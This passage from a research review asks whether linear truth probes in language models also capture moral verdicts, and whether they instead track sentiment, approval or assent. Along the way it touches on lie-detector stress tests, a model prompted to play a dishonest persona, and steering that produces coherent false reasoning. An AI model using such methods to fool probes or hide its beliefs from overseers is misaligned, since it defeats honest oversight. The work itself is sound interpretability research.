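The most convenient source of moral sentences is ETHICS, a collection of over 130,000 short scenarios. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) built it for *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* to measure how well language models predict common moral judgments. For its commonsense section, paid workers wrote a scenario of one or two sentences in which a first-person narrator does something clearly wrong, then a similar one in which the narrator doesn't. Five other workers labelled each scenario, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept it if at least four agreed. Ying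 and colleagues took the ethical part of their truthfulness dataset from these scenarios, including "I told the jury the correct information".

That sentence reports something the narrator did. The report is true or false depending on what happened in court, which the model has no information about. The label records that people don't consider the act wrong, regardless of whether the report is true. "I lied to the jury" would get the opposite label, even if it were an accurate confession. Neither sentence makes a moral claim, so a probe that separates them is separating acts that people accept from acts that they condemn, rather than true moral claims from false ones.

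Hendrycks and colleagues describe the task as a harder version of sentiment prediction, in which the model has to predict whether people would react positively or negatively to an event. Some of it isn't very hard. A program that averaged the word vectors in each scenario, ignoring word order, got 62.9% of the commonsense items right, where guessing gets 50%. Its accuracy fell to 44% on a second test set from which Hendrycks and colleagues had filtered the easy items.

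The label also separates only "wrong" from "not wrong", so a harmless act like buying a newspaper gets the same label as saving a life. It records the opinions of English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain, but these items are uncontroversial, and workers in India agreed with 93.9% of the labels on the short test items. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that misunderstood idioms caused many of the disagreements.

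This makes results on action reports hard to interpret. A factual probe may fail to transfer to these reports because they have no moral truth value, or it may transfer because it responds to how pleasant or normal the act sounds. Neither result is direct evidence about whether "Torture is wrong" shares a representation with "Paris is in France".

### Crossing acts with verdicts

The remedy is to write the test statements as moral claims and pair every act with both "right" and "wrong". A detector that responded only to whether words sound good or bad would score "torture" and "wrong" as −1 and "kindness" and "right" as +1, then add up the scores in each statement.

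| Sentence | Label | Sentiment score |
|---|---|---|
| Torture is wrong | True | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| Kindness is right | True | +1 + 1 = +2 |
| Torture is right | False | −1 + 1 = 0 |
| Kindness is wrong | False | +1 − 1 = 0 |

Pairing each true sentence with each false one gives four pairs. "Kindness is right" scores higher than both false sentences and "Torture is wrong" scores lower than both, so the AUROC is 2/4, or 0.5, which is no better than guessing. On action reports labelled by approval, the same detector would give "I tortured a prisoner" −1 and "I was kind to a stranger" +1, for an AUROC of 1. A probe can therefore succeed on such reports without any access to moral truth, or even to moral opinion beyond the tone of the words.

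Training on only half of the table brings back the negation problem in another form. If every training sentence ends in "is wrong", the true ones are exactly those about bad acts, and the probe will find a blend of truth and badness. On sentences ending in "is right", the true ones are about good acts, so the badness part of the blend pushes the probe toward the wrong answer while the truth part still pushes it toward the correct one. Whether the probe classifies these sentences correctly depends on the relative lengths of the two parts, as with g and p.

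In the four-sentence design, the true sentences are the ones in which the act and the verdict match in tone, bad with bad or good with good. If a model represented this match as a direction, a probe could score perfectly with no notion of wrongness. Adding negated sentences prevents this, because "Torture is not wrong" matches in tone but is false, and "Torture is not right" clashes in tone but is true. Over all eight sentences, four plain and four negated, a detector of matching tone has an AUROC of 0.5, and so does the adding-up detector if "not" has no score of its own.

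Comparisons are a useful further check. "Torture is worse than littering" and "Littering is worse than torture" contain the same words, so any score that only adds up words will rate them equally. The statements should also include acts that sound bad but that nearly everyone accepts, such as amputating a crushed leg to save a patient's life. It also helps to vary tone and truth independently in the factual statements, as in "Arsenic is poisonous", "Arsenic is nutritious", "Spinach is nutritious" and "Spinach is poisonous". Otherwise, a difference between the moral and factual results might come only from the emotional tone of the moral words. A later section covers measurements of how much sentiment contaminates real probes.

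The crossed design removes the tone of the words as an explanation but leaves public opinion in place.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

A two-way probe places every statement on a scale from false to true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) argue in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that this is a mistake, because a model may know too little about a statement to place it. They count a statement as true for a model if the model's knowledge supports it strongly enough, false if that knowledge supports its negation strongly enough, and neither otherwise. For example, "Bissau is in Congo" is false, but it may be neither true nor false for a model that never encountered Bissau in training.

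Their probe combines three linear probes, each of which separates one class of statement (true, false, or neither) from the other two. It uses all the tokens of a sentence, not just the last, because they doubt that information about the sentence's truth always reaches the final token. It also reports a set of possible answers, so an uncertain case can be labelled "true or neither". Across 16 open models, they found that truth and falsehood are not encoded as exact opposites, and that there is a third signal distinct from both.

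They list contested claims among the statements that a two-way probe can't represent, but their "neither" examples are sentences about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". No model has information about Staakess, whereas every large model was trained on thousands of arguments about abortion. Both kinds of sentence fit the definition if the model supports neither side strongly, but a probe trained on sentences about invented things may simply detect unfamiliar names.

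Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) give a reason to take that worry seriously in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*. They trained a probe to separate true sentences from all others in the same number of models, relabeled some of the "neither" sentences as true, and retrained it. The activations stayed the same, so any change in the probe's classifications came from the labels. The table shows how many classifications flipped.

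| Topic | Invented names relabelled as true | Fictional statements relabelled as true |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Medical uses of drugs | 12.2% | 1.3% |
| Word definitions | 40.6% | 8.2% |

Fictional statements, such as one placing the cartoon town of Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, formed a separate cluster and barely moved the probe's boundary. Statements with invented names lay close to the real facts and moved the boundary a lot. Among the word definitions, most of the statements whose classification changed were true ones that the new probe no longer classified as true. These models therefore represent "neither" as at least two categories, which seem to differ in whether the subject appeared in the model's training data.

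Dies and colleagues leave disputed and opinion-based claims to future work, so their results don't yet show where "Eating meat is wrong" would fall. The sentence is as familiar as fictional statements are, but it is phrased like a factual claim. The closest comparison in their data is word definitions, where usage varies and the answers are less clear-cut, and the boundary was most fragile for these. This is another reason, besides the difficulty of labelling them, to keep contested moral claims out of the training set.

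Contested claims are still useful test items. ETHICS contains about 1,000 scenarios from an internet forum on which voters split roughly evenly, although a researcher would have to rewrite these long stories as claims. A three-way probe could then compare four groups: moral claims that nearly everyone accepts, contested moral claims, contested factual claims, and moral claims about invented acts, such as "Plorking is wrong". If the contested moral claims scored like the contested factual ones, that would suggest the model treats both as open questions. If even "Torture is wrong" fell in the "neither" region while "Paris is in France" did not, that would be a difference between moral and factual judgment that non-cognitivists would expect and that a two-way probe would miss.

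## Testing whether a factual truth probe works on moral statements

Ying and colleagues tested transfer between factual statements and moral verdicts both ways, as part of a larger comparison of kinds of truth. Their study comes closest to showing whether the two share a direction. Other researchers have found that truth directions change from task to task even when every task is factual, so the result needs careful interpretation.

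### The statements and the models

The FLEED dataset is named for its five kinds of statement: fictional, logical, empirical, ethical and definitional. For each kind except the ethical, Ying and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write 300 to 600 true claims and turn each into a false one. Gemini either added "not", changed a number or swapped in wrong information ("Captain America's real name is Tony Stark"), so that no single cue marked a sentence as false. After removing poor items by hand, the researchers had about 600 true and 600 false statements of each of these four kinds. The ethical statements are 4,000 items from the commonsense section of ETHICS, all under 100 characters.

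Some of the ethical items, such as "I told the jury the correct information", make no moral claim on their own. In the experiment, however, the user's message describes the act and the assistant replies either "This is wrong." or "This is not wrong." The probe uses only the activations from the reply, so it is tested on a moral verdict. That verdict counts as true if it matches the label that the ETHICS workers gave the act.

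This comes close to the crossed design of acts and verdicts. If good and bad acts each appeared equally often with each verdict, neither the unpleasantness of the act nor the word "not" could predict the answer on its own. The paper does not describe how the acts and verdicts were balanced.

For the other four kinds, the user says "Please tell me a fact" and the assistant states the claim. The ethical items therefore differ from the rest in prompt as well as subject. Poulis and colleagues found that changing the prompt can move a truth direction, so any gap between moral and factual results could come partly from the prompt.

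Most of the experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta. Ying and colleagues repeated the main ones on smaller Llama models and on models from Alibaba's Qwen family, together with their base versions. They trained logistic probes on layer-33 activations averaged over the tokens of the reply. They chose this layer and probe type because the combination gave the best average transfer between kinds of statement, so their transfer scores are somewhat optimistic.

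### How well the probes transferred

Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of statement. Ying and colleagues report that a probe trained on any one of the five kinds also worked well on the other four, so a probe trained on empirical facts could rank ethical verdicts, and vice versa. Transfer among the factual kinds was sometimes almost perfect, with a probe trained on definitions reaching 0.99 on empirical facts. Transfer to and from ethics may be a little weaker, because the appendix lists only definitional, empirical, fictional and logical statements as transferring well to one another.

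The probes failed on some material. In one set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, so a true statement counted as the lie because it violated the user's expectations. A probe trained on these reversed labels scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance, because it ranked most of them backwards. This suggests that it had partly learned literal truth with the sign flipped. The model seems to have kept representing which sentences were true even when its role was to say false ones.

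Ying and colleagues infer a general truth direction from the success of the probe trained on everything together, but that is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose that factual truth lay along an arrow f and moral correctness along a perpendicular arrow m, with nothing in common. True and false factual statements would have activations f and −f, and correct and incorrect verdicts would have m and −m. The combined direction f + m would then classify all of them correctly, because

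(f + m) · f = |f|²

(f + m) · m = |m|²

If a model encoded factual truth along a direction f and moral verdicts along an orthogonal direction m, a probe trained on both would find f + m, which would look like a general truth direction. A probe trained only on facts would find f and do no better than chance on moral verdicts. The evidence that facts and moral verdicts share a representation therefore comes from probes trained on one kind of statement and tested on the other.

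Such a probe could still succeed by detecting particular words. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a paper on baselines for probing, tests for this by training a classifier on wording alone, without access to the model, and giving it the same transfer test. When the training sentences compared numbers and the test sentences were Marks and Tegmark's Spanish translations, the wording classifier scored 0.49, while the published probes had reached 0.97, so wording could not explain the probes' result. The same check would be useful for ethical verdicts, which consist of only two sentences.

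### Comparing the directions

Researchers often compare two probes by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In Ying and colleagues' data, the ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of kinds, including pairs where a probe trained on one kind worked very well on the other. They explain this by noting that an activation in the 70B model has 8,192 numbers but varies mostly along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can differ completely along the other directions with little effect on how they classify statements.

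They therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights each direction by how much the data vary along it. If a and b are the probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, it is

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, which vary independently, the first with a variance of 100 and the second with a variance of 1. Take the probes a = (0.3, 1) and b = (0.3, −1). The two versions of the cosine are

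ordinary: (0.09 − 1) / (0.09 + 1) = −0.83

Mahalanobis: (100 × 0.09 − 1) / (100 × 0.09 + 1) = 8/10 = 0.80

The probes are nearly opposite by the ordinary measure, but their scores mostly agree on the data. The first number in an activation typically shifts each score by about 3, because its standard deviation is 10, while the second shifts it by about 1. The activation (10, 1) scores 4 and 2 on the two probes, and (−10, 1) scores −2 and −4.

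Across all pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the Mahalanobis cosine explained at least 95.7% of the variation and the ordinary cosine at most 55.3%.

The close fit is less surprising given that the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Probe b was trained on the kind of statement in the test and classifies the test statements almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores correlate strongly with b's will also classify them well. The measure shows convincingly that low ordinary cosines are poor evidence of separate representations. It can't show that both probes detect truth, because their scores would also correlate if both responded to how likely a sentence is.

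### Erasing the shared directions

If moral verdicts and facts share a direction, one can remove it and see what is left. Ying and colleagues did this by adapting iterative nullspace projection (INLP). A researcher trains a probe, takes its direction v, scaled to length 1, and subtracts the part of every activation that lies along it:

x′ = x − (x · v)v

The next probe's direction has to be perpendicular to v, and repeating the process gives a series of perpendicular directions that each carry some of the information.

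In their version, stratified INLP, they first ran the procedure on all the kinds of statement together. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on a test in which a model lies about insider trading. They removed five such general directions, then others that only some kinds shared, such as the definitional, empirical and fictional statements. Finally, they trained probes on each kind alone. Most of the resulting directions were accurate on their own kind and near chance on the others.

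Ying and colleagues don't separately discuss the ethical directions from this last stage. If those directions follow the general pattern, the model has some information about whether a moral verdict is acceptable that is unrelated to whether a factual claim is true. However, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing* (2025) warns that INLP, the method Ying and colleagues used, can remove more than the target concept and damage other information in the activations. They acknowledge that INLP erases concepts poorly, and used it because it produces many accurate directions.

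For a cleaner test, Ying and colleagues used LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues prove in *LEACE* that this operation prevents any linear classifier from detecting the erased concept while changing the activations as little as possible. Ying and colleagues erased one kind of truth at a time, retrained all the probes and repeated the transfer tests. Probes for the erased kind fell to chance, while probes for the other kinds classified their own statements as well as before. If a single direction held all the model's information about both factual and moral correctness, erasing it for ethics would also have reduced the factual probes to chance.

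Transfer between the remaining kinds was more informative, because it failed for some pairs and survived for others. Ying and colleagues explain this with a simple model. They suppose that the activation space divides into parts, each of which a particular group of kinds shares. A probe trained on kind A transfers to kind B through the parts that both use. Once LEACE has erased kind E, only the parts that A and B use but E does not are left:

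transfer from A to B ≈ reliance on all parts shared by A and B

transfer from A to B after erasing E ≈ reliance on parts shared by A and B but not E

For example, if erasing ethics broke the transfer from definitions to logic, ethics must have shared whatever definitions and logic had in common.

They then looked for the smallest set of shared parts that could reproduce all their transfer scores. The largest parts belonged to groups of three to six kinds of statement, while parts common to every kind or specific to one were smaller. One such group contained ethical, definitional and logical statements, which could mean that the model treats moral verdicts more like matters of definition than like geography. That interpretation is uncertain because ten kinds of statement can form 1,023 different groups and the calculation is designed to favour solutions that use few of them, so other groupings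 might fit nearly as well. The results more securely show that ethical statements share some directions with some factual ones, and that the overlap differs from one kind to another.

### Steering along the general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, they added either a general truth direction or one of 14 specific ones to the activations at layer 15, then gave the model 1,024 factual questions from a benchmark called SimpleQA Verified. For each question they compared the probability of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name:

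diff = log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Most of the specific directions helped, raising the log-odds of the right answer against the wrong one by 0.05 on average (about a 5% rise in the odds), while the general direction lowered them by 0.07 (about a 7% fall). The effects were larger when the model was already confident, at about +0.10 and −0.11, and very small when it initially favoured the wrong answer. The helpful directions mainly made the wrong answer less likely, whereas the general one raised the probability of both answers but raised the wrong one more.

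Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction is a blend that a probe can read but the model doesn't use, which is the f + m possibility again. They also point out that their general direction contained information about flattery, which would not help with trivia. Their test included no moral questions, so we don't know whether a factual direction would change the model's moral verdicts or whether an ethical direction would change them more. Comparing the same two directions on questions like "Is it wrong to read a friend's diary?" would test this.

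### Studies in which truth directions differ

Other research gives less support for a general truth direction, even for facts. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had three small models answer questions from seven datasets, covering trivia, biology, reading comprehension and arithmetic, and trained probes to predict whether each answer was correct. Probes for two general-knowledge datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, pointed in similar directions and worked on each other's questions. Most other pairs of probes had ordinary cosines below 0.5 and transferred poorly, and the mathematics and biology probes differed from the rest. The correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59.

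Ying and colleagues reply that the ordinary cosine is the wrong measure, but the strongest evidence doesn't use cosines. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six of the datasets and tested it on the seventh, it did much worse than a probe trained on the seventh. No weighted sum of the six separate probes matched that seventh-dataset probe. They also found that a probe trained on all seven datasets at once worked about as well as the sum of seven separately trained probes. They took this as evidence of seven nearly perpendicular directions, whereas Ying and colleagues inferred a general direction from a similar success with joint training.

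Training a probe on more varied data may help it transfer. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* reports that training on over 40 datasets substantially improved transfer, and that variety mattered more than the number of examples. A direction found this way could still be a sum of many more specific directions.

Part of the disagreement is probably about what the probes measure. Azizian and colleagues labelled the model's own answers, whereas Ying and colleagues showed the model statements written by someone else. If a model gets a biology question wrong because it doesn't know the answer, it need not represent its answer as false. A probe may then have to rely on signs of uncertainty, which could easily differ between biology and arithmetic. When a model reads that Paris is in Germany, it knows enough to reject the claim. The FLEED verdicts also come from outside the model,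 so the probe failures that Azizian and colleagues found are less directly relevant to them.

The same difference may affect *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), which compared correctness directions for science reasoning, high-school biology and common misconceptions in five models. No pair had a cosine above 0.31, and most were between −0.17 and 0.17. These are ordinary cosines, so they could hide good transfer. Cosines this small can also be well above chance, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama-3.1-8B's activations, typically have a cosine with a magnitude of only about 0.016.

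Bao and colleagues tested probes on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, using Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on simple factual statements generally scored higher than probes trained on other MMLU questions. If this extends to moral questions, the best moral probe might not be one trained on moral examples, but that would need to be tested.

Poulis and colleagues tested how difficulty affects truth probes, using factual statements that took more and more steps to check, from a single fact about one city up to "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany and 1 in Greece", followed by six names. Probes trained on the simplest statements got worse as the number of steps grew. For simple facts, the directions found at later layers became stable and similar to one another, but for the hardest tasks they never did.

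The ETHICS items in FLEED are short and clear-cut, so they are comparable to the easy end of this scale, while a moral dilemma that requires weighing a promise against an injury is harder. If a factual probe failed on such dilemmas, the reason might be the number of considerations involved rather than their moral content. A fair test would compare the dilemmas with factual problems of similar complexity. Failure on the dilemmas would be evidence against a shared direction only if the probe did better on the factual problems.

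### Truth probes on political and moral claims

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested truth probes on the 70B base version of Llama 3.1. They used a dataset that mixed correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems with political statements about what ought to be done, some typically liberal and others typically conservative. Their methods included a probe trained only on Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons. An ideal method would give the maths solutions extreme scores and the political statements intermediate ones.

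They measured this by the share of the total spread in scores that came from the maths solutions. The share would have been close to 100% if the political claims had all scored near the middle, and 50% if the two sets had been equally spread out. Every method that used no labels for these tasks stayed below 60%, including the number-comparison probe and methods that used no labels at all. Some of them still ranked the maths solutions well, with AUROCs above 0.8.

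So a truth probe does not reliably stay neutral on statements with no agreed answer. This doesn't show that the model represents those statements as true or false, because a probe gives a wide range of scores to anything that varies along its direction, as political leaning may well do. In another test, the smaller 8B model judged comments from a fact-checking website, each labeled separately for accuracy and political stance. When the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly all the methods still produced labels that matched political stance better. A "truth" score for "Taxes on the rich should rise" could therefore largely measure which side the claim comes from.

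*Persona Perspectives* (2026) studies truth probes and morality probes in eight models that adopted liberal or conservative personas, using controversial statements on 12 factual topics and 30 moral ones. When a persona caused a statistically significant shift in a probe's score for one side's statements, the score moved as expected in all but one case, a truth probe in Google's Gemma 3 4B. Both kinds of probe can therefore shift with an adopted viewpoint. Testing each probe on the other's statements would be necessary to determine whether they shift along the same direction in the model's representations or along separate ones.

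### Moral labels without human supervision

A different line of evidence leaves probes aside and asks whether a base model can sort moral claims correctly without being given any labels. The method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), looks for a set of labels that the model itself finds coherent. It starts with random labels on a few items and proposes labels for others. It generally keeps a change if the change raises a score with two parts:

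score = predictability of each label from all the other labelled items − penalty for contradictions

The penalty stops it from labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) used ICM on four base models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. On a test set from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million everyday moral judgments, all four models agreed with the human labels at least 81% of the time, more often than the corresponding chatbots did when prompted. On ETHICS, the gains varied widely by subject. The table gives approximate accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B.

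| Part of ETHICS | Ordinary prompt | ICM |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 65% | 86% |
| Rules and fairness (deontology and justice) | 58% | 80% |
| Utilitarianism | 52% | 60% |

For the commonsense items, the model had to mark claims like "What I did was clearly wrong" as true or false. Mistral-7B's accuracy on these rose from 67% to 96%. A model that has only learned to predict text can therefore sort acts by moral acceptability with very little help. Post-training isn't needed to create this distinction, though it might change how the model stores or uses it. The labelled ETHICS data have been public since 2020, so some of the models may have seen the answers during training.

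ICM works only for distinctions that already stand out to the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which introduced the method, reports that it did no better than guessing when used to elicit an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. ICM's success on moral claims shows that moral acceptability is a prominent pattern, but it doesn't establish whether the pattern is moral truth, social approval or something else that coincides with them. Canavan and colleagues found that methods of this general type tend to pick out the most prominent feature even when prompted for another.

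Pleasantness is one possible explanation for what ICM found. The weak results on utilitarianism are slight evidence against this, since the task in those items is to pick the more pleasant of two events. But the differences in pleasantness are often subtle. For example, one item compares two afternoons of hide-and-seek with a younger brother, one of which ends with him giggling and the other with a nap.

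Alizadeh and colleagues also tested statements about human rights in two forms, such as "women have the right to equal pay" and "women should have the right to equal pay", and counted a refusal to affirm either form as an error. All the models made far fewer errors on the "should" version. The researchers attribute this to the models having learned human aspirations against bias. Some of the errors on the other version might instead be accurate answers, because women lack a legal right to equal pay in some places. Under either explanation, the models responded differently to claims about how things are and claims about how they ought to be.

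### What transfer to the ethical items can show

A FLEED verdict counts as true when it matches the ETHICS workers' label. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), which also uses ETHICS, treats its labels as a working reference, explicitly not as objective moral truth. The transfer result therefore shows that the model's representations of correct factual statements and of moral verdicts that match common opinion have something in common. This is good evidence against completely separate representations, at least for simple and uncontroversial cases in the models tested.

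The model would be willing to say both accepted moral verdicts and familiar facts, and both are likely to come next in a conversation. A factual truth probe that works on moral statements could be detecting either property, so its success is not evidence that the model represents moral verdicts as true. The next section examines a direction in some models that blends positive feeling with willingness to agree.

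There is some evidence that a truth probe responds to more than whether some group of people accepts a claim. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe to separate false claims that people of a past era believed from false claims they rejected. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to that of the truth probe. However, the model may represent present-day opinion very differently from past opinion, and near-zero cosines can be misleading for the reasons given above. Sturgeon and colleagues also caution that their truth probes might track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

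Ying and colleagues report transfer as AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, so it remains open whether the factual probe scores moral verdicts and facts on the same scale. They could check this with their existing activations by applying the probe's factual cut-off to the moral verdicts.

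## Separating truth from agreement, approval and sentiment

A probe trained to detect factual truth may also work on moral verdicts because it is detecting some other property, such as how likely a sentence is, how readily the model agrees with it, how many people approve of it, or how positive or negative its words and subject are. Finding out which property the probe detects requires statements on which truth and the other property differ, such as unlikely truths and likely falsehoods. Several groups have created such statements for facts, but very few exist for moral claims.

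### How likely the text is

Developers post-train models to be honest, so a true answer is usually also a likely one. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reversed that relationship by showing Llama 3.3 (70B) a series of wrongly answered questions, along with a scoring rule that rewarded wrong answers, until the model was more likely to answer the next question wrongly than correctly. A probe that detected likelihood would then have an AUROC near 0. A probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's sentences about cities and Spanish translations scored 0.98, and one trained on the same sentences in a chat format scored 1.00. Four probes trained on other kinds of data scored between 0.40 and 0.64.

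*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) uses true and false statements with similar perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under the model. In Llama 2 7B, probes trained on these statements did about as well as probes trained on an older set in which the two groups differed more in perplexity. Likelihood is therefore a weak explanation for what probes trained on plain facts detect.

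Probes can also rely on wording instead of truth. The wording-only classifier in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained on "larger than" comparisons and tested on "smaller than" ones, got every item wrong. Marks and Tegmark's probe got 7% right in the 13B model and 55% in the 70B one. The reversed direction in the 13B model may therefore have come from wording rather than from how that model represents truth.

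None of these tests included moral statements. Likelihood may be a bigger problem for them, because people rarely write "Torture is fine" except to deny it. The scoring-rule method would still work. A researcher could reward the rejected verdict until the model was likely to give it, then check whether a factual probe still scored the accepted one higher.

### The Valence-Assent Axis

The most direct evidence that models use one direction for both goodness and truth comes from *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025). The researchers gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a post-trained model, 134 statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", chosen so that the model would support about half of them. The model had to reply "A" for support or "B" for opposition. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt and ran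 a principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activations vary most, without using any labels.

At layer 28 of 48, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation and correlated at 0.89 with the model's choice. No other component correlated above 0.3. When the model rated the same statements from 0 to 9 instead, the first component was similar (correlation 0.76), so the result does not depend entirely on the letters.

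Lu and colleagues then found a valence axis and a truth axis in the same way. For the valence axis, the model labelled 80 words, such as "gain" and "loss", as positive or negative. For the truth axis, it labelled 100 statements about alphabetical order, such as that "a" comes before "b", as right or wrong. Lu and colleagues scored the activations from each task on that task's own axis and on the axis from the value statements. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.964 for the words and 0.995 for the alphabet statements. The correlation was 0.988 in a similar test with sums such as "1 + 2 = 4". They named the shared direction the Valence-Assent Axis.

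Adding this direction to the activations made the model label news headlines as more positive. It also made the model favour the positive word in pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect", although the prompt only asked it to choose one. It had no significant effect on neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana", so it wasn't disrupting every choice between two words.

Lu and colleagues steered the model on questions with checkable answers and had it write out its reasoning before answering. When steered to accept that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary, it wrote that "i" comes before "h". On a question about toads and frogs, it emphasized their differences when steered towards "no" and their biological relationship when steered towards "yes". They call false reasoning that fits a false answer a "coherent hallucination". Using a statistical model, they estimated that the strongest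 steering towards the false answer, compared with no steering, multiplied the odds of a coherent hallucination relative to sound reasoning by about 11 for alphabetical order and about 19 for general knowledge.

Steering also changed the model's open-ended arguments, moving its verdict on claims such as "Aliens have visited Earth" steadily from opposition to support. Its reasoning remained sound in 67% of cases under the strongest steering towards opposition, but only 37% under the strongest steering towards support.

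Eight models from four families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, all had an axis of this kind in their middle layers. In every model, steering along it changed value judgments and headline labels and increased coherent hallucinations. All eight were post-trained, so these results don't show whether base models have the axis.

### What the axis measures

Scores on the value axis and the truth axis correlate at 0.995, but the axes could still point in different directions. This correlation is the Mahalanobis cosine that Ying and colleagues used to predict transfer, and it can be high when the ordinary cosine is low. If true and false statements lie far apart, any axis with a reasonable component along the gap will sort them in the same way. The correlation is therefore good evidence that the value axis sorts simple true and false statements, but weak evidence that it encodes the same property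 as the truth axis.

The supplement to Lu and colleagues' paper also gives the direct similarity between the axes, and how well scores on the axis predicted both the model's own answer of "right" or "wrong" and the correct answer. The table shows the results for the alphabetical statements.

| Model | Correlation of scores | Similarity of axes | AUROC for the model's own answers | AUROC for the correct answers | Model's accuracy |
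|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.999 | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.719 | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.947 | 0.521 | 1.000 | 0.887 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.660 | 0.986 | 0.916 | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.741 | 0.382 | 0.969 | 0.748 | 69% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.950 | 0.511 | 1.000 | 0.706 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.995 | 0.640 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.994 | 0.526 | 0.978 | 0.961 | 90% |
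| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.988 | 0.606 | 0.938 | 0.999 | 78% |

In seven of the eight models, the axis predicted the model's own answers better than the correct ones, and the gap was widest in models that often got the alphabet wrong. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly reflects the model's internal confidence. The largest model is an exception, because it answered only 78% of the questions correctly but its axis separated true from false statements almost perfectly. An axis that only tracked whether the model was about to answer "yes" or "no" would not do this. In that model at least, the axis seems to carry information about truth that the answers don't.

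The position of the measurement also favours the yes/no reading. In all three tasks, activations were measured just before the model chose between a favourable reply ("A", "Positive", "right") and an unfavourable one, so they had to contain whatever determined the next token. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports a related problem in models that write out their reasoning. At the positions tested, probes recovered the answer the model was about to mention much more accurately than its final answer. The largest source of variation just before a reply may therefore reflect little more than which reply is coming.

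The word pairs are the best evidence that valence is involved as well, since choosing between two words doesn't require agreeing with anything. But "correct" and "incorrect" express agreement and disagreement, so it would help to know whether steering had as much effect on pairs that don't, such as "gain" and "loss". The direct similarities with the valence axis ranged from 0.33 to 0.68, far higher than those between random directions, so the axes overlap.

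These results are strong evidence that the models have a common direction for favourable answers, and that this direction can override the model's factual knowledge. They are weaker evidence that the models represent "good" and "true" in the same way. On simple facts, a model's assent almost always matches the truth, so a shared direction for assent would be enough to explain why a factual probe works on moral verdicts.

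### When the model endorses a wrong answer

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separates a model's judgment of an answer from the answer's correctness. Four models with up to 14 billion parameters answered maths problems and questions about film actors, with several attempts at each question. Lu kept one correct and one wrong answer per question, then asked the model in a separate prompt, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" The analysis used only confident judgments. Lu took activations from the last token of the original answer, before the model was asked to judge it, so the model was not about to say "yes" or "no".

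This gives four groups of answers, with average activations μ_A (correct and endorsed), μ_B (correct but rejected), μ_C (wrong but endorsed) and μ_D (wrong and rejected). One direction for the model's judgment and another for correctness follow from them:

judgment = ½ [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)]

correctness = ½ [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)]

The two add up to μ_A − μ_D. A researcher whose data contain only answers that the model judges accurately would find this sum and could easily mistake it for a truth direction.

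Lu took directions from one subject and tested them on the other, using only answers where the model's judgment and correctness disagreed. The judgment direction predicted the model's judgments in all eight tests, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction scored between 0.17 and 0.44 on correctness, which is worse than guessing. Even the plain difference between correct and wrong answers, computed without using the model's judgments, ranked wrong answers the model endorsed above correct ones it rejected. Adjusting for answer likelihood and length did not change the pattern.

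This is strong evidence against a transferable direction for truth itself in these models, but it is what we would expect of a belief, since someone who wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia takes a false sentence to be true. But Lu points out that the judgment direction may reflect endorsement of, or commitment to, an answer rather than a check on whether it is correct. To separate belief from assent, researchers need cases in which the model knows the right answer but gives a different one.

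### When the model knows the answer and says something else

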